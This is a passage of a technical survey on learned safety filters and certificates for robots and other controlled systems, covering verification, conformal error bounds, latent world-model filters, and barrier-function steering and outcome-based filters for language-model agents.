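A network can also represent a Lyapunov function L or a barrier function h. Kushwaha and Biron consider both well suited to learning, because the conditions on L and h can be stated in terms of functions that a network can learn. Training tests these conditions at sampled states and penalises every violation. For instance, if L must fall but rises at a rate of 0.2 at some state, the penalty there might be 0.2. For a barrier function, training penalises positive values in error states, negative values in states known to be safe, and violations of the barrier condition.

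He and colleagues learn a barrier function from an expert controller, such as an emergency braking system. They run the expert from many starting states and mark each run as safe if it obeys the constraints and ends in a known safe set. They then look for functions h and Q that satisfy

Q(x, expert's action) ≥ β × h(x) and h(next state) ≥ Q(x, u),

where β is a constant below 1. If h is zero or more, the expert's action makes Q zero or more. Any action with Q of zero or more leads to another state where h is zero or more, so the agent can choose any such action and is free to do better than the expert.

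He and colleagues prove that suitable functions exist whenever the expert can keep the system safe from some set of starting states. But the computer checks the inequalities only at samples, so the functions it finds may not satisfy them elsewhere.

### A small error can hide a lost state

Suppose the car with maximum braking of 5 m/s² is 9 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s. It needs 10 metres to stop, so V is −1 and the car can't avoid hitting the wall. If a network overestimates V by 1.5 metres, its output is 0.5 and the filter lets the driver continue. Even if the car brakes fully at that moment, it hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s.

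At 60 metres from the wall, the same error would turn a value of 50 into 51.5 and make no difference. But ordinary training penalises the error equally in both places, so a low average error doesn't show that the edge of the safe set is in the right place. A last-moment filter makes this worse because it waits to intervene until the system is close to that edge. Choosing the action with the highest Q also favours actions whose values the network overestimates.

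The designer could raise the threshold and require an estimate of at least 2 metres, but needs to know how large the error can be. Several methods either find a limit on the error or check the certificate without one.

### Searching for counterexamples

Formal verification means trying to prove that a certificate's conditions hold in every state of a region. It usually alternates between two programs, a learner that fits a network to sampled states and a verifier that searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition. The learner adds any such counterexample to its samples and trains again. The certificate is proved if the verifier establishes that no counterexample exists.

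A verifier can cover infinitely many states by grouping them into boxes. For each box, it calculates limits on the network's output and on how fast that output changes. If a condition requires some quantity to be positive, and the verifier finds that it lies between 0.1 and 0.6 throughout a box, every state in the box passes. If the limits are −0.1 and 0.5, the result is undecided, because the true range is usually narrower than the limits and may be entirely positive. The verifier then splits the box and checks each part.

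The computation needed for splitting grows exponentially with the number of variables. Halving the range of every variable once turns one box into 64 when there are six variables, and into about 69 billion when there are 36. Verifiers reduce the computation by splitting only the undecided boxes, but it still grows exponentially in the worst case.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used a similar idea in their grid check, relying on Lipschitz constants to cover the states between grid points. According to He and colleagues, such constants are hard to estimate for a neural network, and it is doubtful that they can be usefully estimated for unknown dynamics.

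A successful verification, like any model-based proof, holds only for the equations it used. The method can't yet handle Oh and colleagues' four-legged robot, because they treat the simulator as a black box, which leaves the verifier without equations.

### Tightening the constraint

A stricter constraint can compensate for the learning error if the designer can bound that error. He et al. start with a valid barrier function h for which some action always achieves h(next state) ≥ β × h(x). They define the exact Q as the smaller of l(x) and h(next state)/β, and assume the network's estimate is always within ε of it.

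The obvious filter would permit only actions with an estimated Q of zero or more, but an error could then leave the agent with no permitted action. He and colleagues therefore loosen the filter and tighten the constraint by these amounts:

- The filter permits any action whose estimated Q is at least −ε × (1 + β)/(1 − β).
- The designer constructs h for the stricter constraint l(x) ≥ ε × 2β/(1 − β).

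With β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the filter accepts estimates down to −0.3, and h has to keep l at 0.2 or more. If h has fallen to −0.2, the safest action has a true Q of at least −0.2, so its estimate is at least −0.3 and the filter permits it. Any permitted action has a true Q of at least −0.4, so h in the next state is at least half of that, or −0.2. The agent therefore always has a permitted action, and h never falls below −0.2. Because h includes a margin of 0.2, l never becomes negative.

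The margin depends heavily on β. With the same error of 0.1, it is 0.2 for β = 0.5 but 1.8 for β = 0.9 and 19.8 for β = 0.99, which may leave no safe states. He and colleagues prove a similar result for functions learned from an expert. They exclude certificates trained by reinforcement learning because the learning error of those certificates may have no limit. The theorem also requires the error bound ε to hold for every state and action it covers, and confirming this again takes some form of verification.

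### Bounds from sampled trajectories

Statistical methods do not require checking every state. The designer draws starting states at random, simulates the learned policy from each, and compares the lowest value of l along the trajectory with the network's prediction. Conformal prediction uses these comparisons to compute a bound on the network's error for new starting states.

Suppose the designer simulates 99 starts and sorts them by how much the network overestimated V. If the 95th smallest overestimate is 1.2 metres, the network will overestimate V by at most 1.2 metres for a new start with a probability of at least 95%. If the designer then accepts only starts with an estimate of at least 1.2 metres, no more than 5% of all starts will be accepted and still lead to an error state. Among the accepted starts, the share that lead to an error state can be higher than 5%, because it is taken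 over fewer starts.

The number of simulations needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so the method works for large systems as long as someone can simulate them. Oh and colleagues recommend using it to check their networks after training. They also suggest simulating the backup policy while the robot operates, much as model predictive shielding does.

The guarantee holds only on average over starting states, so the failures may all come from one small region that the network classifies as safe. It also requires the simulated disturbances to resemble the real ones, and new starting states to come from the same distribution as those in the test. A filter that brings a car to the edge of the safe set more often than the test did would violate the requirement on starting states.

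### Calibration during operation

Successive states of a moving robot depend on one another, so ordinary conformal prediction doesn't apply to them. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* describes a filter that adjusts its threshold as the robot moves. After each step, the filter calculates the Q-learning target from the new state and compares it with the network's earlier estimate. It then uses past overestimates to set a margin for the next action. If the agent's action doesn't clear the margin, the filter switches to the learned safe policy.

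In the first experiment, the designer permits errors in 20% of steps, where an error is an overestimate that exceeds the margin. The filter keeps a running error allowance, which falls by 0.04 after an error and rises by 0.01 after any other step. A lower allowance means a wider margin. The increases and decreases balance when one step in five is an error, so the long-run error rate approaches 20%, even if conditions change.

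This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because the target depends on the same network's estimate for the next state. If the network overrates both states by a similar amount, the comparison reveals little. The theorem limits how often the learned value falls below its predicted bound, not how often the robot enters a true error state. The theorem can also hold even if errors cluster at the most dangerous moments.

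The first test used a simulated car that moved at constant speed and steered past two obstacles using images. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, in which the learned value was below the required minimum.

| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random changes in speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
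| Random changes in steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

In a harder task from Safety-Gymnasium, the car spent 287 of 1,000 steps below the minimum without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with the strictest adaptive threshold. But both filters nearly prevented the car from doing its task. It reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the strictest adaptive one. The network that controlled the filters also determined which steps counted as violations, so the step counts are only indirect evidence about collisions.

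### Dexterous manipulation on a real robot

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on real hardware. A robot hand with 16 joints had to move a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife or a wineglass into one randomly chosen position after another. Dropping the object counted as an error, and l was 0.3 metres minus the object's distance from the hand.

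Their filter doesn't learn V. A network adds a small correction to every action and earns a reward for each step until the object falls, with less reward for larger corrections. In simulation, Chuang and colleagues compared it with filters that learn V using the discounted equation. These are the results for the rubber duck:

| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% |
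| Learned corrections | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| Learned V, smallest change | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Learned V, last-moment switching | 79.3% | 8.2% |

Chuang and colleagues observed that objects often slipped from a seemingly stable grip after a barely visible finger movement. They suggest this may be why constant small corrections work better than predicting which action will cause a drop. The comparison covers only one object, and the filters that use V are sensitive to their settings, so it doesn't show that learning V is generally worse.

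Tests on the real hand covered 4,800 attempted goals over 13.3 hours. With motion-capture cameras tracking the object, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a depth camera on the wrist, the filter cut drops from 88 to 46. Most of the remaining drops involved the wineglass, which fell 40 times with the filter and 51 times without it.

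The filter was less useful in tasks unlike those it was trained on. When the hand had to pick up the duck and put it down upright, it succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts without the filter and 3 of 10 with it. The filter has no certificate, so its safety record applies only to conditions like those in the tests.

### How large a system can have a proof?

Researchers have computed forward reachable sets for linear systems with hundreds of variables. For nonlinear systems, grid methods can handle up to about six variables, and exact decomposition has handled up to ten. Published formal proofs for neural certificates have mostly covered systems with fewer than ten variables.

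The race car has eight variables, which already made it too complex for Dallas and colleagues to compute its exact safe set. The four-legged robot has 36 variables. The robot hand and its object have at least 44, counting a position and a speed for each of the 16 joints and each of the six ways the object can move. For these machines, the evidence of safety comes from trials. The theorem by He and colleagues sets no limit on the number of variables, but someone must first establish a bound on the network's error across all the states and actions it covers.

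## What if the error states cannot be written as a formula?

It is easy to see that a robot has spilled a bag of sweets, but hard to write a constraint function l(x) for a spill. The state x would have to include the position of every sweet and the shape of the soft bag, and the robot's cameras can't measure either while the sweets are still inside. A torn bag and a harmful reply from a chatbot are also easy to recognise but hard to express in physical variables.

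All the methods described so far need a formula l for the error states. Researchers have found substitutes that leave some of the specification until the system is running, and they differ in how much they leave. At one extreme, the designer fixes a rule in advance and the agent measures where it applies. At the other, a user types what counts as an error while the robot is working.

### Measuring the constraint along the way

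A Mars rover may damage itself if it tries to climb a slope of more than 30 degrees, but its designer may have no map of the slopes. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents an algorithm for such cases, called SafeMDP. Geibel and Wysotzki assumed that the designer knows the error states, but SafeMDP requires only that the agent can take noisy measurements of a safety quantity r, which must stay above a minimum. The constraint function is r minus that minimum, and its values are unknown at first.

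They assume that r is Lipschitz continuous, so that there is a limit on how fast it changes with distance, and that the agent starts in a set that the designer knows to be safe. A Gaussian process turns the measurements into a confidence band for r in every state. The agent may enter a new state only if

- r is above the minimum there, judging by the band and the limit on how fast r changes,
- the agent can reach it in one step from a state it already accepts, and
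- the agent can get back from it through states that are also safe.

As with Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, the third condition keeps the agent out of craters that it could enter but not leave.

Among the states it accepts, the agent finds those where a measurement could extend the safe region and measures the one with the widest band. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an error state. They also prove that, after finitely many measurements, it finds the whole region that safe exploration can reach, to within a chosen accuracy. The original guarantee therefore holds in a probabilistic form without a known l, provided the designer supplies the smoothness limit and the agent knows exactly where each action leads.

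SafeMDP was tested with a simulated rover on terrain data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. In 525 rounds, the rover explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of a crater. A rover that ignored the need to return got stuck, and one that ignored the slope limit tried an unsafe climb.

In these tests, Turchetta and colleagues fixed the multiplier β at 2, which by their formula gives a band of about 1.4 standard deviations. With an information gain of 10 and δ = 5%, the theorem would require a band of about 1,500 standard deviations after 525 measurements, and the rover could hardly move. The rover's clean record is therefore an experimental result, much like SafeOpt's results with a rule-of-thumb β.

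### Learning the error states from images

A slope gets steeper gradually, so the rover can detect danger early by measuring the slope. But the number of sweets on the table stays at zero until the first one falls, when it may be too late to save the rest. To prevent a spill, the robot has to predict it from earlier camera images.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, do this with a latent safety filter. For a robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles, they built it in these steps:

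1. Record the robot. They collected 1,300 runs, of which 1,000 used random actions, 150 lifted the bag without a spill and 150 spilled the sweets.
2. Train a world model, which has two parts. An encoder turns the camera images into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. A transition network predicts the next z from the current z and the action.
3. Label the images that show a spill, and train a classifier l(z) that is positive for safe images and negative for spills.
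4. Learn V(z) with the discounted equation for the safety value function, using the world model as the simulator, so that the real robot doesn't have to spill anything more.
5. During operation, predict the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If V is above a small threshold there, let the action through. Otherwise, switch to the learned safest policy.

The people who label the images only have to recognise a spill. Reachability analysis finds the states from which a spill has become inevitable. In a simulated task, the arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In one recording, the classifier marked only frame 28, where the red blocks lay on the table. V was already negative at frame 14, when the red blocks had just begun to tip.

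The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against collisions would have been too strict. Across 50 starting positions, the unfiltered policy knocked over a block in 36% of runs, although its training had included a penalty for this. The latent filter reduced this to 20%, and the arm completed the task in the other 80%. A filter that instead estimated the probability of an error allowed errors in 28% of runs with a risk threshold of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.05, it still allowed errors in 22% of runs and left the task unfinished in 70%.

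Nakamura and colleagues checked the learned V against an exact grid solution, using a simulated car with three state variables that had to avoid a round obstacle. Their filter, which worked mainly from images, wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. They also tested the learned policy from 250 starting states where the exact policy could avoid the obstacle, and it avoided the obstacle from 240 of them. A network that received the car's true position did so from 246, so working from images reduced performance only slightly.

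The test on the real arm used a policy trained on unsafe demonstrations. The bag was secretly sealed when people demonstrated the task, so the policy had learned to lift it by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 grasps without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In 3 of those 4, only one Skittle fell out. The improvement is large, but with only 15 grasps, the 95% confidence interval for the spill rate with the filter is about 8% to 55%.

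The equation for V is the same as before, but it now describes the world model. Nakamura and colleagues point out that even an exact solution would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the model and the classifier. When the model predicts several possible next states, their equation averages V over them instead of taking the worst case, so a likely good outcome can outweigh an unlikely spill. They state that their implementation has no formal assurance, because errors in the world model, the classifier and V can combine.

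### When the world model is wrong

The same filter worked with Skittles bags in other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent a spill with two kinds of M&M's bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the transition network had not been trained on how a stiffer bag moves.

A wrong model can make the filter too cautious or too permissive. The car's model, when trained on data without right turns, caused the filter to reject every state from which only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. A filter that is too permissive is more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes how a world model may predict a harmless outcome for a situation that its data don't cover, so that the filter allows an unsafe action. It proposes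 training several prediction networks and treating any state where their predictions disagree as an error state.

However, networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show this with a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone missing from the training data. The networks' disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and the car hit an obstacle. The adaptive filter that compares a network's value estimate with its training target also failed, because the estimate and the target came from the same wrong model.

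Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. Recent prediction errors determine a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V within that radius. If the model predicts well, the radius stays small and the filter rarely interferes. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered away in time.

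They also tested four filters on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. With each filter, they replayed 20 recordings of successful throws and 20 of failed ones under each of three conditions, 480 runs in all. All the filters prevented many failures under familiar conditions. When the images arrived late, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as Cao and Bansal's. Replayed actions don't respond to what happens, so these runs don't show how the filter would work with a policy that reacts to it.

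When Cao and Bansal changed the conditions in simulation, treating unfamiliar states as errors gave the fewest failures, but the robot often stalled. Their own filter completed more tasks, but it can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, so a single surprise can still cause an error.

Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings from their simulated arm, there is at least a 95% chance that this happens in no more than 30% of the steps plus 17 steps, or 47 steps in a run of 100. Like other conformal bounds, the theorem requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, and the filter's interventions can break this condition. For these reasons, Cao and Bansal make no formal claim about safety.

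### Naming the error while the robot works

A latent filter trained to prevent spills doesn't protect a vase. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids retraining the filter for every new constraint by letting the user specify the error with an image. The filter treats a latent state as an error state if its similarity to the image exceeds a calibrated threshold. During training, any recorded image can serve as this image, so V learns to handle many possible constraints.

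Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, state each constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". A pretrained network combines the sentence with the camera images and the robot's joint positions, and the filter learns one Q for all constraints. The safety value of a scene can therefore change with the sentence. The table compares this filter with a set of filters that each learned one constraint, using 50 simulated scenes per task. All of the filters worked from images.

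| Task and measure | No filter | One filter per constraint | Language-conditioned filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block: collisions | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Move a block: task completed | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wipe a table: collisions | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Wipe a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Stack three blocks: right order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Stack four blocks: right order | 0% | 50% | 64% |

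The unfiltered policy always scored zero on order because the researchers placed a wrong block nearest the gripper. The language-conditioned filter clearly responds to the sentence, but its collision rates are far too high for a robot that people rely on for safety. It also removed hardly any dirt.

In a further test, the unfiltered policy steered the arm towards one object at a time. With the filter, the arm hit the forbidden object in 26% of runs and, in 74%, touched an object that the sentence didn't mention, so the filter wasn't just avoiding every object. With objects it had never seen in training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the filter largely failed to distinguish forbidden objects from the others.

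Language also replaced only part of the formula. During training, l was still the distance to the named object minus a minimum, calculated from exact positions in the simulator. The sentence only selected which distance to use. Tabbara and colleagues would have preferred to use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to judge whether an error had occurred. They tested eleven such models on 250 images with a violation and 250 without. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the violations and correctly identified 95.2% of the other images as free of violations. Four of the eleven detected fewer than 2% of the violations. The test covered models up to GPT-5.5, and later ones may do better.

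*CrossSafe* transfers a filter between robot bodies instead of constraints. The same gripper movement can be safe for one robot but make another hit an obstacle with its elbow, so the filter's input includes the position and speed of every link of the arm. *CrossSafe* trains the filter on four simulated two-armed robots at a time and tests it on a fifth. The collision rate fell from 64.1% without a filter to 39.8% on the robots used in training and 49.8% on the new one. With a filter trained on a single robot, the rate on new robots was 54.4%.

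Despite these averages, collisions rose from 51.6% to 56.0% on one of the five robots when it was the new one. A designer therefore can't assume that the filter will help an untested robot, and *CrossSafe* offers no formal guarantee that it will.

### A conversation as a controlled process

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) treats an AI system and the person using it as a single controlled system. In its example, a child asks a chatbot how to make food. A check on the reply alone would find nothing wrong with "Put it in a bowl and microwave it," but the child may choose a metal bowl and start a fire. A filter that looks ahead would change the reply to tell the child to use a microwave-safe bowl.

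The parts of the control problem correspond as follows.

| | Braking car | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | The AI system's internal representation of the conversation so far |
| Action | Braking | The next word or sentence, or an online action such as a purchase |
| Disturbance | A wet patch | What the user says and does next |
| Error set | The car has hit the wall | The user is injured, financially ruined or otherwise deprived of a critical need |

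The full state would also include the outside world and the user's beliefs and intentions, but the system can't observe these directly. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore define the filter's error set as all internal states in which the system judges that harm may have occurred. Given an l for this set, V satisfies the familiar equation, with a maximum over the system's replies and a minimum over the user's possible responses.

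The designer has to limit those responses, as with any disturbance, and might exclude users who knowingly harm themselves, for example. Bajcsy and Fisac then prove a general theorem about safety filters. If the backup policy is safe at the start, the filter keeps the system out of the error set whatever the original policy proposes, as long as the user's behaviour stays within the limit.

The theorem requires a monitor that correctly predicts whether the backup policy will work, and it applies only to the chatbot's internal state. If the chatbot represents a metal bowl as glass, the theorem can hold even when the real bowl catches fire in the kitchen. The paper proposes this kind of filter but does not test one.

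### Filters for agents that act on text

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, put part of the proposal into practice for agents built on language models. Ordinary guardrails classify the agent's output and block it if it looks unsafe. But refusing to act isn't always safe. If an agent steering a car toward an obstacle stops giving commands, the car crashes.

They define error states by outcomes instead of wording. For a shopping agent that must keep the user's bank balance above a month's living costs, l is the balance minus those costs, and a negative l means an error state. Suppose the balance is 2,300 dollars and the costs are 2,000. Buying something for 250 dollars leaves l at 50. If a subscription that can no longer be cancelled takes another 100 dollars the next day, l falls to −50. The purchase therefore leads to an unrecoverable state, although nothing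 in its text is harmful.

The filter's only input is text, such as a web page or a description of the road. It learns Q with the discounted equation and also learns a backup policy that proposes a safer action. Pandya and colleagues tested it in simulated driving, online shopping and advice to a driver. It predicted violations more accurately than guardrails trained on text labels, and it reduced the agent's constraint violations without a loss in task performance. The same filter worked with several language models without access to their weights.

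These results support defining errors by their consequences when a simulator can calculate them. For a bank balance, l is a simple formula, and the hard part is predicting the balance. The evidence doesn't extend to harms such as psychological distress, which no simulator can yet score reliably. There is also no proof that the learned filter finds every unrecoverable state.

A formal guarantee is easier to keep when the error set and the system model both describe the physical world. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025), a language model commands a small wheeled robot, and a filter uses forward reachability to check the commands several steps ahead. The error states are collisions, so it doesn't matter how the language model arrived at a command. Under the method's assumptions, the filter guarantees that the robot avoids obstacles, but it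 takes more computation than a learned filter that sometimes allowed collisions.

### Steering a language model from the inside

Other researchers apply barrier functions to the language model itself. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) collects hidden states from safe and harmful answers and trains a barrier function h to be positive for the safe ones and negative for the harmful ones.

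If h becomes negative during writing, the method changes the hidden state before the model continues. It treats the change from one token to the next as the action u, and picks the u closest to the model's own change that satisfies

h′ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Since h is negative at this point, it has to rise. A formula gives the solution directly, as in the quadratic program for the braking car.

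Unlike a car, the hidden state has no limit on how far it can move in one step. Every hidden state is therefore recoverable in this model, so the filter needs no V. But the filter doesn't predict what the user might do with an answer. A reply about the bowl would pass unless its hidden state resembled those of harmful answers in the training data.

Tran and colleagues tested four families of language models against ten kinds of attack meant to elicit harmful text. Their method substantially lowered the attacks' success rates while preserving the models' performance on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. It calculated corrections 58 to 79 times faster than the closest earlier method. The labels are rough because every token in a harmful answer counts as unsafe, including a harmless opening. Tran and colleagues state that the barrier guarantee holds only if the learned functions capture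 the intended safety property. The attack tests can provide evidence that this condition is met, but they can't prove it.

A barrier filter may also let the text come arbitrarily close to the edge of the permitted set. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, combine barrier and Lyapunov functions to keep text at least a fixed distance from the boundary beyond which a classifier counts it as toxic. They prove that the model maintains this margin if it starts with one and if the model and classifier meet certain conditions. So far they have demonstrated this in simulations of a small transformer. The margin helps against small disturbances, but not against a toxic sentence that the classifier places well inside the safe region.

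### If the error set is wrong

Even with a perfect V for the bank balance, the shopping agent could still send the user's medical records to a stranger, because doing so costs no money. The drone's designer made the same kind of mistake by forgetting the ceiling, but anyone who reads the drone's formula can see that the ceiling is missing. A designer can't find a classifier's gaps by reading its weights, and has to look for them with test examples instead.

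Bajcsy and Fisac propose drawing the error set from several sources. Designers can write general rules, and a language model can supply common sense about everyday dangers. Users can state their own needs, such as avoiding an allergen, and the system may infer others from their behaviour. In an example they call anecdotal, they showed GPT-4 a conversation about making popcorn, and it pointed out that the advice had not mentioned whether the bowl was microwave-safe. Tabbara and colleagues' image test suggests that such judgments can miss many errors, at least in robot scenes.

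Using more sources makes it less likely that the list omits a known danger, but it can't prove that the list is complete. A larger error set also leaves fewer safe states. If a designer includes everything that any user might consider harmful, the system may have no permitted reply.

### If people disagree

Bajcsy and Fisac try to limit disagreement by separating needs from values. Needs, such as not being injured, become hard constraints, while values, such as a preferred tone, go into the objective, where the system can trade them against each other. This helps with clear cases, but people can still disagree about whether something is a need, since an insult that barely bothers one user may seriously harm another.

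Letting each user name the errors avoids the need for a single definition, but the filter then has to infer what the user meant. In one of Tabbara and colleagues' tests, the instruction was to grasp a cube of a certain colour, but the only object of that colour was a cylinder. The filter guided the robot to the right-coloured objects in the correct order in 64% of runs. Tabbara and colleagues note that whether it should have done so or refused to act depends on what the user wanted. Better training can't settle this unless someone decides which behaviour is correct. A personal error set also doesn't protect other people whom the user's request might harm.

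### If nobody can predict the user

Fisac and colleagues could measure their drone's thrust on a scale and bound the disturbance. Nobody has a comparable bound on what a person might do after reading a sentence. If the analysis allows every possible response, almost any advice can lead to harm, since someone could misuse a recipe or a train timetable. Limiting it to sensible responses avoids this problem, but the guarantee no longer covers the child with the metal bowl.

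Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to generate a range of plausible responses, so that the bound can depend on the conversation. A chatbot that has reason to think it is talking to a child could then prepare for mistakes an adult cook would be unlikely to make. The analysis needs only the set of responses, not their probabilities, so unusual users count as much as typical ones. However, the set now comes from a learned model, and the proof does not cover any response the model never generates.

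For this reason, they expect statistical assurances for the foreseeable future rather than guarantees that hold whenever the stated assumptions do. Such assurances can leave out rare events with severe consequences. When they wrote the paper, ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users. If each had one conversation a week and one in a million led to serious harm, about 100 people would be harmed every week.
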